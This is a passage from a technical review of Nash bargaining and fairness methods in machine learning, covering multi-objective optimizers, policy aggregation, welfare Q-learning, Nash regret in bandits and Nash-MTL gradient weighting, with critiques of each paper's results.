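Their main test is a neural network that learns to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Its three objectives are to reduce its errors in the left, middle and right thirds of the space. The network blends the outputs of three smaller networks, one centred on each third. In the first phase, these smaller networks act as competing players. Each adjusts only its own parameters to reduce the error in its own third, until all three players' gradients are close to zero. The optimizer then records the three losses $\delta_i$ as the disagreement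 point. In the second phase, the optimizer trains all the parameters together to increase the product of the improvements $g_i = \delta_i - f_i(\theta)$, where $f_i$ is the current loss. Each step also pulls the parameters back towards the equilibrium from the first phase, with a strength that fades over time.

The second phase starts with every gain at zero, and noisy updates can push a gain below it. A crude remedy is clamping, which replaces any gain below a small positive number with that number. The logarithm is then always defined, but a party below the threshold has a gradient of zero, so the trainer has no reason to help it or to avoid making things worse. An offset restores the gradient at the price of moving the zero. Foglia and colleagues use a smooth alternative and minimize

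$$-\sum_i \log\Big(\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{\kappa}\log\big(1 + e^{\kappa g_i}\big)\Big),$$

with $\kappa = 5$ and a tiny constant $\varepsilon$. The inner expression, called softplus, is close to $g_i$ when the gain is well above zero and stays positive when the gain is negative.

If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the weight on a party's gradient is about $1/g_i$ for large gains and about 3.6 at a gain of zero. It never exceeds 5, whereas with the plain logarithm it grows without bound as the gain approaches zero. The formula has two drawbacks. If a gain is so negative that the softplus is small compared with $\varepsilon$, the weight falls towards zero and the party has little influence on training, as with clamping. And because $\kappa$ is a fixed number, the result now depends on the units of the losses.

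The optimizer had the lowest total test error at all three learning rates. The table compares it with the best competing method at each rate, averaging over ten runs of 500 steps. PCGrad removes conflicting parts of the objectives' gradients, and MultiAdam balances losses of different sizes.

| Initial learning rate | Two-phase optimizer | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.153 | 1.215 (PCGrad) |
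| 0.001 | 1.293 | 1.873 (PCGrad) |
| 0.0001 | 1.334 | 2.086 (MultiAdam) |

These results are only weak evidence for the choice of disagreement point. At the highest learning rate, the difference of 0.06 is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about 0.08 for both methods. At the lower rates, the comparison is uneven because the two-phase optimizer used the listed rate only in its second phase. Its first phase always used a rate of 0.1, so the optimizer may have made most of its progress before the low rate took effect.

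Foglia and colleagues also trained an image generator on handwritten digits. Adding the bargaining phase gave better image-quality scores than continuing with the competitive phase alone. In a check with one random seed, stopping the competitive phase earlier or later made little difference to the final loss. None of these experiments compares the equilibrium with another disagreement point.

The method also requires dividing the parameters among the parties. This is natural when each objective has its own small network, but a language model has no block of parameters that belongs to one group of users. Different divisions would define different games, and a game can have several equilibria with different losses.

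### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids choosing a zero point or units by using each party's ranking of the available policies. Allowing lotteries makes the number of policies infinite, so the paper replaces a policy's position in the ranking with a volume.

They describe each policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. A party's return is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards. All achievable lists of frequencies form a convex body $\mathcal{O}$ with flat sides. Party $i$'s score for a policy $\pi$ is the share of this body that the party likes no better than $\pi$:

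$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\operatorname{vol}\{\pi' \in \mathcal{O} : J_i(\pi') \le J_i(\pi)\}}{\operatorname{vol}(\mathcal{O})}.$$

A score of 0.8 means the party likes the policy at least as much as 80% of all policies. Multiplying the party's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the score.

The score can replace utility in several voting rules. Borda count maximizes the sum of the parties' scores, and max-quantile fairness maximizes the lowest score. To find the max-quantile policy, an algorithm picks a score $q$, estimates the return each party needs to reach $q$, and checks whether any policy gives all parties those returns. It then tries a higher $q$ if such a policy exists and a lower $q$ if not.

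There is always a policy that gives every party a score of at least $1/e$, or about 37%, however many parties there are. *Policy Aggregation* proves this using the policy at the centre of mass of $\mathcal{O}$. By a theorem of Grünbaum, any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least $1/e$ of the volume on each side. The policies that a party likes no better than the central one lie on one side of such a cut, so they make up at least $1/e$ of the volume.

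Alamdari and colleagues also claim that no higher guarantee is possible, but their example doesn't establish this. In the example, there are as many actions as parties, and each party wants a different action. Choosing evenly among the actions gives everyone a score of about 63% when there are many parties. The claim holds if each party instead wants to avoid a different action.

Their experiments simulate an inspector who can check at most one of five warehouses at a time. Neglected warehouses become risky and then have incidents. The parties care about different warehouses, and their penalties are on different scales. The table shows results for five parties, each concerned with one warehouse, averaged over ten random instances. For these measurements, each party's worst possible return counts as 0 and its best as 1. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all parties do equally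 well.

| Rule | Gini index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of returns | 0.439 | 0.050 |
| Minimum return | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

With ten parties who cared about random sets of warehouses, max-quantile again had the lowest inequality (0.063), but Borda count had the higher Nash welfare (0.680 against 0.647). The sum and the minimum did badly partly because they used the raw penalties, whose scales differed. Those scales would not have affected a policy that maximizes Nash welfare with each party's worst return as its zero, but Alamdari and colleagues did not test one. The experiment therefore shows that max-quantile and Borda count did better than the sum and the minimum, but not whether they would do better than the product.

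Volume also depends on how the designer lists the actions, which is arbitrary. Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b, and party 1 wants a while party 2 wants b. An even mix of a and b gives both parties a score of 50%. If the designer lists b twice, as two buttons that do the same thing, more of the possible mixtures favour b, so the even mix scores 75% for party 1 and 25% for party 2. The max-quantile policy then uses a about 29% of the time instead of 50%. The duplicate button doesn't affect Nash welfare if the disagreement point is fixed.

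Computation is another limit. Alamdari and colleagues write that scaling beyond thousands of parties, states and actions will need better algorithms, and a language model has far more possible states than that.

### Using only directions

Besides having a different unit or zero, a learned reward may rank all outcomes correctly but stretch some differences between them and compress others. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes, including reward models fitted to comparisons, hand-designed rewards and parties who exaggerate. This kind of distortion can change which outcome Nash's rule selects.

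In one example, two parties must agree on a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Party 1 has a cost of $x^2$, party 2 has a cost of $(x-1)^2$, and each has a cost of 1 if they disagree. The Nash solution is 1/2. If party 1's cost is recorded as $x^4$ instead, party 1's ranking of the numbers stays the same, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60. Party 1 still wants to move towards 0 and party 2 towards 1. A method that uses only these directions gets the same input for both problems, so it can't find the Nash solution to both.

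Gupta and colleagues therefore propose a different solution, the Direction-based Bargaining Solution, or DiBS. Let $x_i^*$ be party $i$'s preferred outcome and $\ell_i$ its cost. Each step is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \alpha_k \sum_i \|x_k - x_i^*\| \, \frac{\nabla \ell_i(x_k)}{\|\nabla \ell_i(x_k)\|},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the step size. The fraction is an arrow of length one that shows the direction in which party $i$'s cost rises fastest. DiBS moves the other way, and the further a party is from its preferred outcome, the harder it pulls. A distortion that preserves the party's ranking changes the length of its gradient but not its direction, so dividing by the length removes the effect.

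In the example, party 1 pulls towards 0 with strength $x$ and party 2 pulls towards 1 with strength $1 - x$. The pulls balance at 1/2 for both versions of party 1's cost. The strengths have to depend on distance, because if both parties always pulled equally hard, the pulls would cancel everywhere and the process would stay wherever it started.

Gupta and colleagues prove that DiBS converges if the costs are smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). It ends at a Pareto stationary point, where, to a first approximation, no small step helps every party at once. In one experiment, ten agents chose positions in a plane. Each wanted to be near the centre, near half of the other agents and away from the rest. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and DiBS solutions all looked reasonable. After the researchers squared the costs of half the agents, keeping the signs, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky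 solutions shifted heavily in favour of those agents, while the DiBS solution stayed the same, as the theorem requires.

The other experiment tested whether DiBS can work from yes-or-no answers. Ten simulated investors had to agree on a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks, and the algorithm estimated each investor's preferred direction by asking whether one portfolio was better than another. More questions gave better results, and larger portfolios needed more of them. Even with very few questions, the median relative error stayed below 1, which means only that the typical result was closer to the exact DiBS solution than the starting point was.

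DiBS has no disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement. If party 1's cost without an agreement were 0.1 instead of 1, that party would refuse any $x$ above about 0.32, but DiBS would still choose $x = 1/2$. DiBS also compares distances instead of utilities, and distances depend on how one describes the outcomes. If the parties bargained over $y = x^2$ instead of $x$, DiBS would choose $y = 1/2$, which is $x \approx 0.71$. The meaning of distance is fairly clear for a portfolio or a position in a plane, but much less clear for the parameters of a neural network.

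Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, adapt DiBS to networks that learn several tasks. They extend the convergence theory to nonconvex losses, with the weaker guarantee that some subsequence of the steps approaches a Pareto stationary point. To reduce the computation per update, they let the tasks bargain over a small change to the parameters, of length at most $\varepsilon$. Each task's preferred parameters then lie at the same distance $\varepsilon$ from the current ones, so the one-step version of the method weights all tasks equally, and its update is the sum of their normalized gradients. Gupta and colleagues had rejected that rule because it can stall at an unfair point.

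Murthy and colleagues report that their method is competitive on standard vision and chemistry benchmarks. It does much better than competing methods on a two-objective test problem and a set of robot tasks when the losses are badly scaled, for example when one loss is raised to the fourth power. The one-step and multi-step versions performed similarly. These results support normalizing the gradients but are not evidence that the distances in DiBS improve the compromise.

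## Training a policy on the product of long-run returns

Each party's return can vary between episodes, so a trainer maximizing the product of returns must decide whether to average over episodes before or after multiplying. The two orders can favour different policies and need different algorithms.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

The earlier example of a coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) shows the difference. If these are the returns of two policies and the system tosses the coin at the start of each episode to choose between them, the product of the expected returns is 25, but the product in every episode is 9. A third policy that always gives both parties 4 has a product of 16 by both measures.

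In an example from Fan and colleagues, a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has expected returns of (0.5, 0.5), although one party gets nothing in each episode. Averaging the returns before multiplying them gives the welfare of expected returns, which favours the coin toss, while multiplying first gives expected welfare, which favours the third policy. Fan and colleagues optimize expected welfare because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every episode.

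The welfare of expected returns suits parties who take part in many episodes and care about their totals. Over 1,000 episodes, the coin toss gives each party about 5,000 and the third policy gives each 4,000. If the returns measure utility, the welfare of expected returns is also the quantity in Nash's theorem, because Nash's utilities already account for gambles.

Expected welfare suits an episode that happens only once, if the trainer cares about how the parties end up relative to each other. However, it can override the parties' unanimous preference for the coin toss. If the parties dislike risk and would rather have a certain 4, the trainer can express this in each party's utility. With the logarithm of the amount received as the utility, both orders favour the third policy.

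The order of taking expectations and computing welfare still matters after such a correction, because only expected welfare can depend on whether the parties do well at the same time. Suppose one policy gives both parties 9 or both parties 1, with equal chances, and another gives 9 to one party, chosen by a fair coin flip, and 1 to the other. Each party has an equal chance of getting 9 or 1 under either policy, so the geometric mean of their expected returns is 5 in both cases. The expected geometric mean of their returns is 5 under the first policy and 3 under the second.

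When averaging comes last, the product, its root and its logarithm can rank policies differently. A policy that gives both parties 6 half the time and 1 otherwise has an average product of 18.5, which is higher than the 16 from a policy that always gives both parties 4. But its average geometric mean is 3.5, which is lower than 4. The average of the summed logarithms is the same for the two policies in the previous paragraph. Fan and colleagues define expected welfare with the geometric mean.

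### Why the past matters

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In each state it normally takes the action with the highest estimate. With a single reward, the best action in a state doesn't depend on the rewards already received, because they add the same amount to the total whichever action comes next.

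The action that maximizes expected welfare can depend on what each party has already received, as well as on the current state. Suppose the last action in an episode can give party 1 three more units or party 2 two more, and the state is the same whatever the parties have received so far. If they have received (4, 1), the final products are 7 and 12, so party 2 should get the units. If they have received (1, 4), the products are 16 and 6, so party 1 should.

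Fan and colleagues show how much welfare a policy can lose if it depends only on the current state. In their example, one of $n$ parties, chosen at random, receives 1 unit. The system then reaches a state in which the policy must give 1 unit to every party except one. A policy that uses the history can leave out the party that already has a unit, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. Without the history, the policy leaves out that party only with probability $1/n$. Otherwise another party ends with nothing and the geometric mean is 0. With ten parties, the expected geometric mean is 0.1 instead of 1.

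The welfare of expected returns doesn't reflect this loss. If the forgetful policy leaves out a party at random, each party's expected return is $1/n$ from the first step and $1 - 1/n$ from the second, for a total of 1.

In principle, a designer could make ordinary Q-learning work by including the accumulated rewards in the state and giving the welfare as the reward at the end of the episode. But the table of Q-values would become enormous. With five parties who can each have between 0 and 100 units, each original state would turn into more than 10 billion states.

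Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can solve the problem in general, even when nothing is random. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible items among several people to maximize the geometric mean of their utilities. They turn each item into a state and each person into an action. Taking action $i$ in state $j$ gives item $j$ to person $i$, and the episode ends when all the items are gone, so a good policy gives a good division. The division problem is known to be hard even to approximate. There is some constant factor within which no efficient algorithm can always approximate the optimum, unless P = NP, and the same must hold for the policy problem.

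The proof doesn't apply to the welfare of expected returns, because a policy can then give an item to one of two people, each with probability one half. In expectation, this is the same as splitting the item in half, and dividing goods that can be split is a much easier problem.

### A table of lists

Fan and colleagues propose an approximate method called Welfare Q-Learning. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ is a list with one estimate per party instead of a single number. The algorithm also keeps a list $r_{acc}$ of the rewards each party has received so far in the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, reduces the value of later rewards, and $c$ counts the steps taken. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

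1. For every available action $a$, it computes $r_{acc} + \gamma^c Q(s,a)$, each party's estimated total for the whole episode. It takes the action whose list has the highest welfare, except that it sometimes picks an action at random to explore.
2. It observes the list of rewards $r$ and the next state $s'$. There it finds the action $a^*$ whose list of future rewards has the highest welfare, ignoring $r_{acc}$.
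3. It moves $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a^*)$.
4. It adds $\gamma^c r$ to $r_{acc}$ and increases $c$ by one.

This finds the best policy in the example with the lucky party, because the first step accounts for who has already received a unit. But the second step ignores past rewards, so the table can underestimate what the system could achieve.

Suppose the parties have (5, 0) so far and there is no discounting. Action A adds (0, 6) and ends the episode. Action B leads to a choice between (3, 3) and (0, 10). The table records (3, 3) for B because (0, 10) has a product of zero on its own. The algorithm therefore compares (5, 6) with (8, 3) and takes A, for a product of 30. Taking B and then (0, 10) would have given (5, 10), for a product of 50. Fan and colleagues describe the table's entries as estimates of a lower bound and do not guarantee that the policy is optimal.

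They claim that the table always converges, but their argument has a gap. It relies on a lemma that an update brings any two tables closer together, and the lemma fails when two actions nearly tie. Suppose one table lists (9.01, 1) and (1, 9) for the two actions in some state, and another lists (9, 1) and (1, 9.01). The tables differ by only 0.01, but the first passes (9.01, 1) back to the preceding state and the second passes back (1, 9.01). After the update they differ by about 8, reduced slightly by discounting.

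The experiments used two simulated grid worlds. In the first, a taxi serves several routes, each with an unlimited supply of passengers, and carries one passenger at a time. Each route counts as a party. In the second, the system collects gold, gems and swords, which appear at random places and may disappear again. An episode lasted 10,000 actions, and Fan and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared their algorithm with three others:

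- linear weighting, with the fixed weights that gave the highest Nash welfare in a search
- the table learned by Welfare Q-Learning, used without the memory of past rewards
- a rotation among policies that each serve one party, with the best switching interval they could find

Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare in both environments. In the taxi world, linear weighting had the highest average reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every route. The rotation did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning there, using a switching interval of 227 steps that was found by search. It did worse in the second world, where a system pursuing only one resource ignores others nearby.

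Fan and colleagues also tested the effect of units. At first, the policy trained with linear weighting tended to neglect swords. When they raised the reward for a sword to 50, it collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash version collected about the same mix of resources as before.

These results support remembering past rewards, since the same table did worse without the memory. They don't show that expected welfare was a better target than the welfare of expected returns, because no competing method optimized the latter. Learning also slowed as the number of parties grew, and this kind of table is only possible with few states.

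### Maximizing the welfare of expected returns

If the trainer averages first, the problem becomes convex. As in *Policy Aggregation*, one describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$ of an episode. Let $r_i(s,a)$ be party $i$'s reward, $\rho(s)$ the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The problem is then to maximize

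$$\sum_i \log\Big(\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) - d_i\Big)$$

subject to $q_h(s,a) \ge 0$ and

$$\sum_a q_1(s,a) = \rho(s), \qquad \sum_a q_{h+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q_h(s,a).$$

The first equation sets the starting probabilities. The second requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. The objective is concave because each party's return is a weighted sum of the frequencies. With a concave objective and linear constraints, any local maximum is global, and standard solvers can find it. Mandal and Gan use this structure, with $d_i = 0$, to prove the guarantee of $1/n$ described earlier.

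The solution gives a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability $q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$. This policy doesn't need a memory of past rewards, because expected returns depend only on the frequencies, and a policy without memory can produce any frequencies that one with memory can.

The program needs a variable for every combination of step, state and action, and it needs the transition probabilities. Larger systems use a policy gradient instead, which estimates from sampled episodes how to change the policy's parameters $\theta$. Let $R_i$ be what party $i$ receives in a sampled episode and $J_i$ its expected return. Using the weights $1/(J_i - d_i)$ from the first section, the gradient is

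$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_i \frac{R_i}{J_i - d_i}\Big) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken at step $t$. The trainer collects a batch of episodes, estimates each $J_i$, and gives each episode the score in the large round brackets. It then makes an ordinary update with that score and repeats the process.

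The three policies from the start of this section can serve as three possible actions, with $d = (0, 0)$. If the system nearly always chooses (9, 1), the weights are about 1/9 and 1. An episode with (9, 1) then scores 2 and one with (1, 9) scores 9.1, so the trainer makes (1, 9) more likely. When the system chooses these two actions equally often, both weights are 1/5. Both actions then score 2 and (4, 4) scores only 1.6, so training stops at this equal mix.

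The trainer knows only an estimate $\hat{J}_i$ from the batch, and using it makes the gradient biased. Even if $\hat{J}_i$ is right on average, its reciprocal is too high on average. Suppose a party receives 1 or 3 with equal probability and its disagreement value is 0, so the correct weight is 1/2. In a batch of two episodes, the mean is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average weight is

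$$\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac13 \approx 0.583,$$

which is 17% too high. With 100 episodes, the error is about 0.25%. If the error were the same for every party, it would change only the size of the update. But it is larger for parties with noisy returns or small gains, so they get too much weight.

Using the same episodes for the weights and the gradient causes a second error. With a single episode and $d_i = 0$, the estimate $\hat{J}_i$ is just $R_i$, so every party contributes $R_i/R_i = 1$ to the score whatever happened, and the update contains no information about which actions were good. In larger batches, both errors shrink roughly as one over the number of episodes. The trainer can instead estimate $J_i$ from separate episodes, which removes only the second error, or from a running average, which is less noisy but lags behind the policy.

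Expected welfare has neither problem. The trainer can compute the geometric mean of what the parties received in each episode and use it as an ordinary reward, which gives an unbiased gradient. But the best policy may be very hard to find, and it must depend on what each party has already received.

### Learning in an unknown environment

Mandal and Gan analyse how quickly a system can learn to maximize the product of expected returns without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. They measure regret, which is the product under the best policy minus the product under the policy used in each episode, summed over all $T$ episodes.

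The algorithm counts observed transitions and keeps a set of transition models that are plausible given the counts. Before each episode, it finds the plausible model and the policy that together give the highest predicted welfare, then follows that policy. If the prediction was too high, the algorithm uses the new data to correct the model.

With $n$ parties, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

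$$n H^{n+1} S \sqrt{AT},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For the minimum return, the bound is $H^2 S\sqrt{AT}$, which doesn't depend on the number of parties. Mandal and Gan also prove that for the product, any algorithm has a regret of order at least

$$n \left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^{n} \sqrt{SAT}$$

in some environment, so regret must grow exponentially with the number of parties.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the product can be as large as $H^n$ for $n$ parties and $H$ steps, which is 100,000 for five parties and ten steps. If all five parties have returns of 5 and one return falls to 4.9, the product drops by 62.5, but the geometric mean drops by only 0.02.

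In the environment used to prove the lower bound, all parties have the same rewards, so their interests don't conflict. The system must find the one hidden action that is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state. Over a long enough run, the best policy's product is about $(H/2)^n$. The lower bound per episode, as a share of that product, is of order $n\sqrt{SA/T}$, which grows only linearly with the number of parties.

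If the best policy gives each party half of the maximum $H$, dividing the upper bound by that policy's product of returns still leaves a factor of $2^n$. The two bounds therefore don't settle whether the number of episodes needed for a given percentage accuracy must grow exponentially with the number of parties.

The order of averaging also matters for the minimum. If the same parties take part in all $T$ episodes, one can add up each party's returns before taking the lowest total. Mandal and Gan show that a different algorithm lowers the regret bound by a factor of $H$ under this weaker measure.

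### Nash regret in bandits

In bandit problems, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, and there are no changing states. Many papers on Nash welfare in bandits treat each round, such as each patient in a trial, as a party. Nash regret is the average reward of the best option minus the geometric mean of the expected rewards over the rounds. It is never smaller than ordinary average regret, because a geometric mean can't exceed the average.

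*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* considers options described by $d$ features, with expected rewards that are a weighted sum of the features. It improves the bound on Nash regret from one that grew as $d^{5/4}$ to one of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The problem is difficult because early exploration can include very bad options, and a few of those can sharply lower a geometric mean.

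The algorithm therefore tosses a coin to choose between two ways of exploring. One is to select informative options. The other is to sample options so that the expected reward is at least $1/(d+1)$ of the best available. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the algorithm can switch to any of several standard algorithms. The same method works for other members of the isoelastic family, but the bound gets worse below $\alpha = 0$, where the worst rounds count for more. At $\alpha = -2$, it is $2d$ times as large.

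Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that this measure averages too early. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two patients gets a treatment worth 0.9 and which gets one worth 0.1. Each patient's expected reward is 0.5, so the geometric mean of the expectations is 0.5. But the geometric mean of the rewards in any actual trial is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. Ghosh therefore computes the geometric mean along each run and then averages over runs. This calculation uses each chosen treatment's average effect as the reward, so it still averages out the randomness in patients' responses before taking the geometric mean.

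The new measure is stricter because trying an option with an average reward of zero even once makes the geometric mean for the whole run zero. Ghosh therefore assumes that every option's average reward is above some positive minimum, though the algorithm doesn't need to know the minimum. It tries all $k$ options in rotation until one has accumulated enough reward, and then favours options with high estimated rewards or high uncertainty. The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log T / T}$, about the same rate as under the older measure. A similar bound holds with high probability for a single run, which is more relevant to a clinical trial conducted only once.

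The guarantee is informative only for very long runs. With the constants in the proof, the rotation ends only when one option has accumulated a reward of $3{,}780 \log T$. For $T = 10{,}000$, the longest run in the simulations, this is about 34,800, but the total reward can't exceed 10,000 because the reward per round is at most 1. The simulations, in which regret fell as runs got longer, therefore can't have tested both phases of the algorithm with those constants.

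*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang and Xu, 2026) multiplies utilities across agents instead of across rounds, which is closer to training on behalf of several parties. Each option yields several kinds of reward, and each agent weights them differently. The agents exchange estimates over an unreliable network and look for the mix of options that maximizes the product of their expected utilities. The total regret is at most of order $T^{3/4}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for an algorithm that only looks for Pareto-optimal options. Wang and Xu attribute the difference to the fairness requirement.

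The comparison doesn't establish this. The paper reports that earlier algorithms reach a rate of $\sqrt{T}$ for Nash welfare when a central learner can pool all observations, so the slower rate may come from the difficulty of sharing information. The paper also calls the $T^{3/4}$ rate unavoidable without proving a lower bound. Its proof for the Pareto algorithm requires an uncertainty margin to become smaller than the differences between options. Those differences are at most 1, but the margin includes a constant greater than 1.

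### Choosing among trained systems

A developer can also train systems on other objectives and then pick the one with the highest Nash welfare. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) did this with groups of agents that learn separately in the same simulated world. Some agents had a "social preference", an extra training term for how the others were doing, based on either the others' true rewards or the agent's own estimates of them.

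In the game Clean Up, five agents earn a point for each apple they eat. Apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and cleaning the river earns nothing. Mohamed and colleagues tried 108 training settings with three random seeds each. They picked one setting by total return and another by Nash welfare, penalizing settings whose results varied between seeds. They then trained new agents under both settings with eight new seeds.

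| Setting picked by | Apples eaten | Nash welfare | Lowest agent's return | Cleaning done by the two lowest earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1,405 | 65 | 5.3 | 86% |
| Nash welfare | 1,353 | 270 | 251.5 | 51% |

The second group ate 4% fewer apples, a difference well within the margin of error, and divided them almost equally. In the first group, a few agents did most of the cleaning while the others ate. Total return doesn't measure this difference in how the apples were divided.

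The two settings also used different kinds of learner. In the first, agents were given the others' true rewards and weighed their own outcomes against the others'. In the second, they used estimated rewards and were averse to inequality. The result therefore shows that selecting by Nash welfare can find a better method in a varied set, but not that training on Nash welfare would have the same effect. Within a single type of learner, selecting by Nash welfare and by total return usually led to the same setting. For the type that won on total return, the setting selected by Nash welfare had slightly lower Nash welfare on the new seeds than the one selected by total return (61 against 65), so three seeds were sometimes too few for a reliable choice.

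Selecting by Nash welfare can also favour groups that are equal because they produce little. In another game, Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten. For the inequality-averse learner, selecting by Nash welfare instead of total return reduced the harvest from 271 apples to 209 and raised Nash welfare from 15 to 30. Agents with no social preference did equally well on both measures.

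Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before multiplying, so taking turns raises the product. This matters in a third game, Escape Room, where three of five agents must each give up 1 point to open a door and the other two gain 10 each. In most successful groups, the same three agents did this every time. The total was 17 points per episode, and Nash welfare was 6.96, calculated after adding a constant to keep the returns positive.

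When agents kept a record of past episodes and gave less weight to their own gains if they were ahead, they shared the losses. The total fell to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. But Nash welfare rose to 7.50, and even the worst-off agent gained on average. Multiplying the agents' returns within each episode would have ranked this group lower, since at least three agents still lose points whenever the door opens.

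## Bargaining over each gradient step

A trainer can also apply Nash's rule to each parameter update instead of to the finished policy. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) do this in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* for neural networks that learn several tasks at once, such as labelling the objects in a photograph and estimating their distances. In their method, Nash-MTL, each task is a party to the bargain.

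### The bargain over one step

Let $g_i$ be the direction in parameter space in which task $i$'s loss falls fastest, with a length equal to the rate of the fall. If the trainer moves the parameters by a small step $d$, the loss falls by about $g_i \cdot d$. This first-order improvement is the task's utility. The feasible set contains every step no longer than some small $\varepsilon$, and disagreement means not moving, so every disagreement value is zero. (In this section, $d$ is the step and not a disagreement point.)

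This set-up avoids two difficulties of bargaining over whole policies. The allowed steps form a ball and the utilities are linear, so the feasible utilities form a convex set without the need for lotteries. Adding a constant to a task's loss also doesn't change its gradient, so an unknown constant doesn't affect the bargain.

The Nash solution maximizes $\sum_i \log(g_i \cdot d)$. A longer step in the same direction raises every utility, so the best step has the full length $\varepsilon$. At the best step, the gradient of the objective must point in the same direction as $d$. Otherwise, turning $d$ slightly would raise the objective without making the step longer. Therefore

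$$\sum_i \frac{1}{g_i \cdot d}\, g_i = \lambda d$$

for some positive $\lambda$. Only the direction matters for now, so we can set $\lambda = 1$, which gives

$$d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i, \qquad \alpha_i\,(g_i \cdot d) = 1.$$

Each task's weight is the reciprocal of its gain, as in the gradient of Nash welfare, but here the gain comes from a single step.

Suppose two tasks have gradients at right angles, with lengths 1 and 10. Then $g_i \cdot d = \alpha_i \|g_i\|^2$, so $\alpha_i = 1/\|g_i\|$. The weights are 1 and 0.1, so both tasks contribute equally to the step's direction. If the trainer added the gradients without weights, the step would point almost entirely in the second task's direction.

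Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$. The weights are equal by symmetry, so $\alpha^2(1 + c) = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{1 + c}$.

| Cosine $c$ | Weight on each task | Gain of each task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| −0.9 | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| −0.99 | 10 | 0.1 |

The weights grow without limit as the tasks approach direct opposition. With $\lambda = 1$, the step has length $\sqrt{K}$ for $K$ tasks, because $d \cdot d = \sum_i \alpha_i (g_i \cdot d) = K$. The step is therefore equally long in every row of the table, even when it barely improves either task.

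For any two tasks, Nash-MTL divides each gradient by its length and adds the results. With three or more tasks, the angles between the gradients also affect the weights. Suppose two tasks have the same gradient $(1, 0)$ and a third has $(0, 1)$. Adding the normalized gradients gives $(2, 1)$, while the Nash step is $(1.41, 1)$. Listing a task twice therefore still moves the step towards it, but by less than when the normalized gradients are added.

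### Computing the weights

For three or more tasks, the trainer usually has to find the weights numerically. Navon and colleagues first minimize the total gain $\sum_i g_i \cdot d$ over all positive weights for which every $\alpha_i(g_i \cdot d)$ is at least 1. This problem is convex and often gives an exact solution. If it doesn't, they add $\sum_i \log(\alpha_i (g_i \cdot d))$ to the quantity they minimize, using a linear approximation of it, and solve again, up to 20 times. On one of their image datasets, one round gave accurate weights in 91.5% of updates, and 20 rounds in 93.5%. The extra rounds made no significant difference to the trained network.

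There is also a more direct way. Setting the derivatives of

$$\tfrac12 \Big\|\sum_i \alpha_i g_i\Big\|^2 - \sum_i \log \alpha_i$$

to zero gives exactly the equations for the weights. This function is convex, so a standard solver can find its minimum without a sequence of approximations.

Computing the gradients takes up the larger share of the extra training time. A backward pass traces a loss back through the network to every parameter. Training on a sum of losses needs one backward pass per update, while Nash-MTL needs one for each task. When Navon and colleagues trained on 11 tasks, going through the training data once took 6.76 minutes with Nash-MTL and 0.54 minutes with the plain sum.

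Keeping the same weights for several updates reduced the running time, because each update then needed only one backward pass. Recomputing the weights every 50 updates took 0.69 minutes. In a test with ten simulated robot tasks, recomputing them every 100 updates cut the running time to about a fifth. The success rate fell from 91% to 87%, a difference of about one standard error.

Another shortcut, used by some methods, is to take gradients with respect to the network's last shared layer of features instead of all the shared parameters. With 11 tasks, this made Nash-MTL about six times faster, but it was then no more accurate than training on the plain sum. The weights depend on the angles between the gradients, which can be quite different for the features and for the parameters.

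### Fair steps and final outcomes

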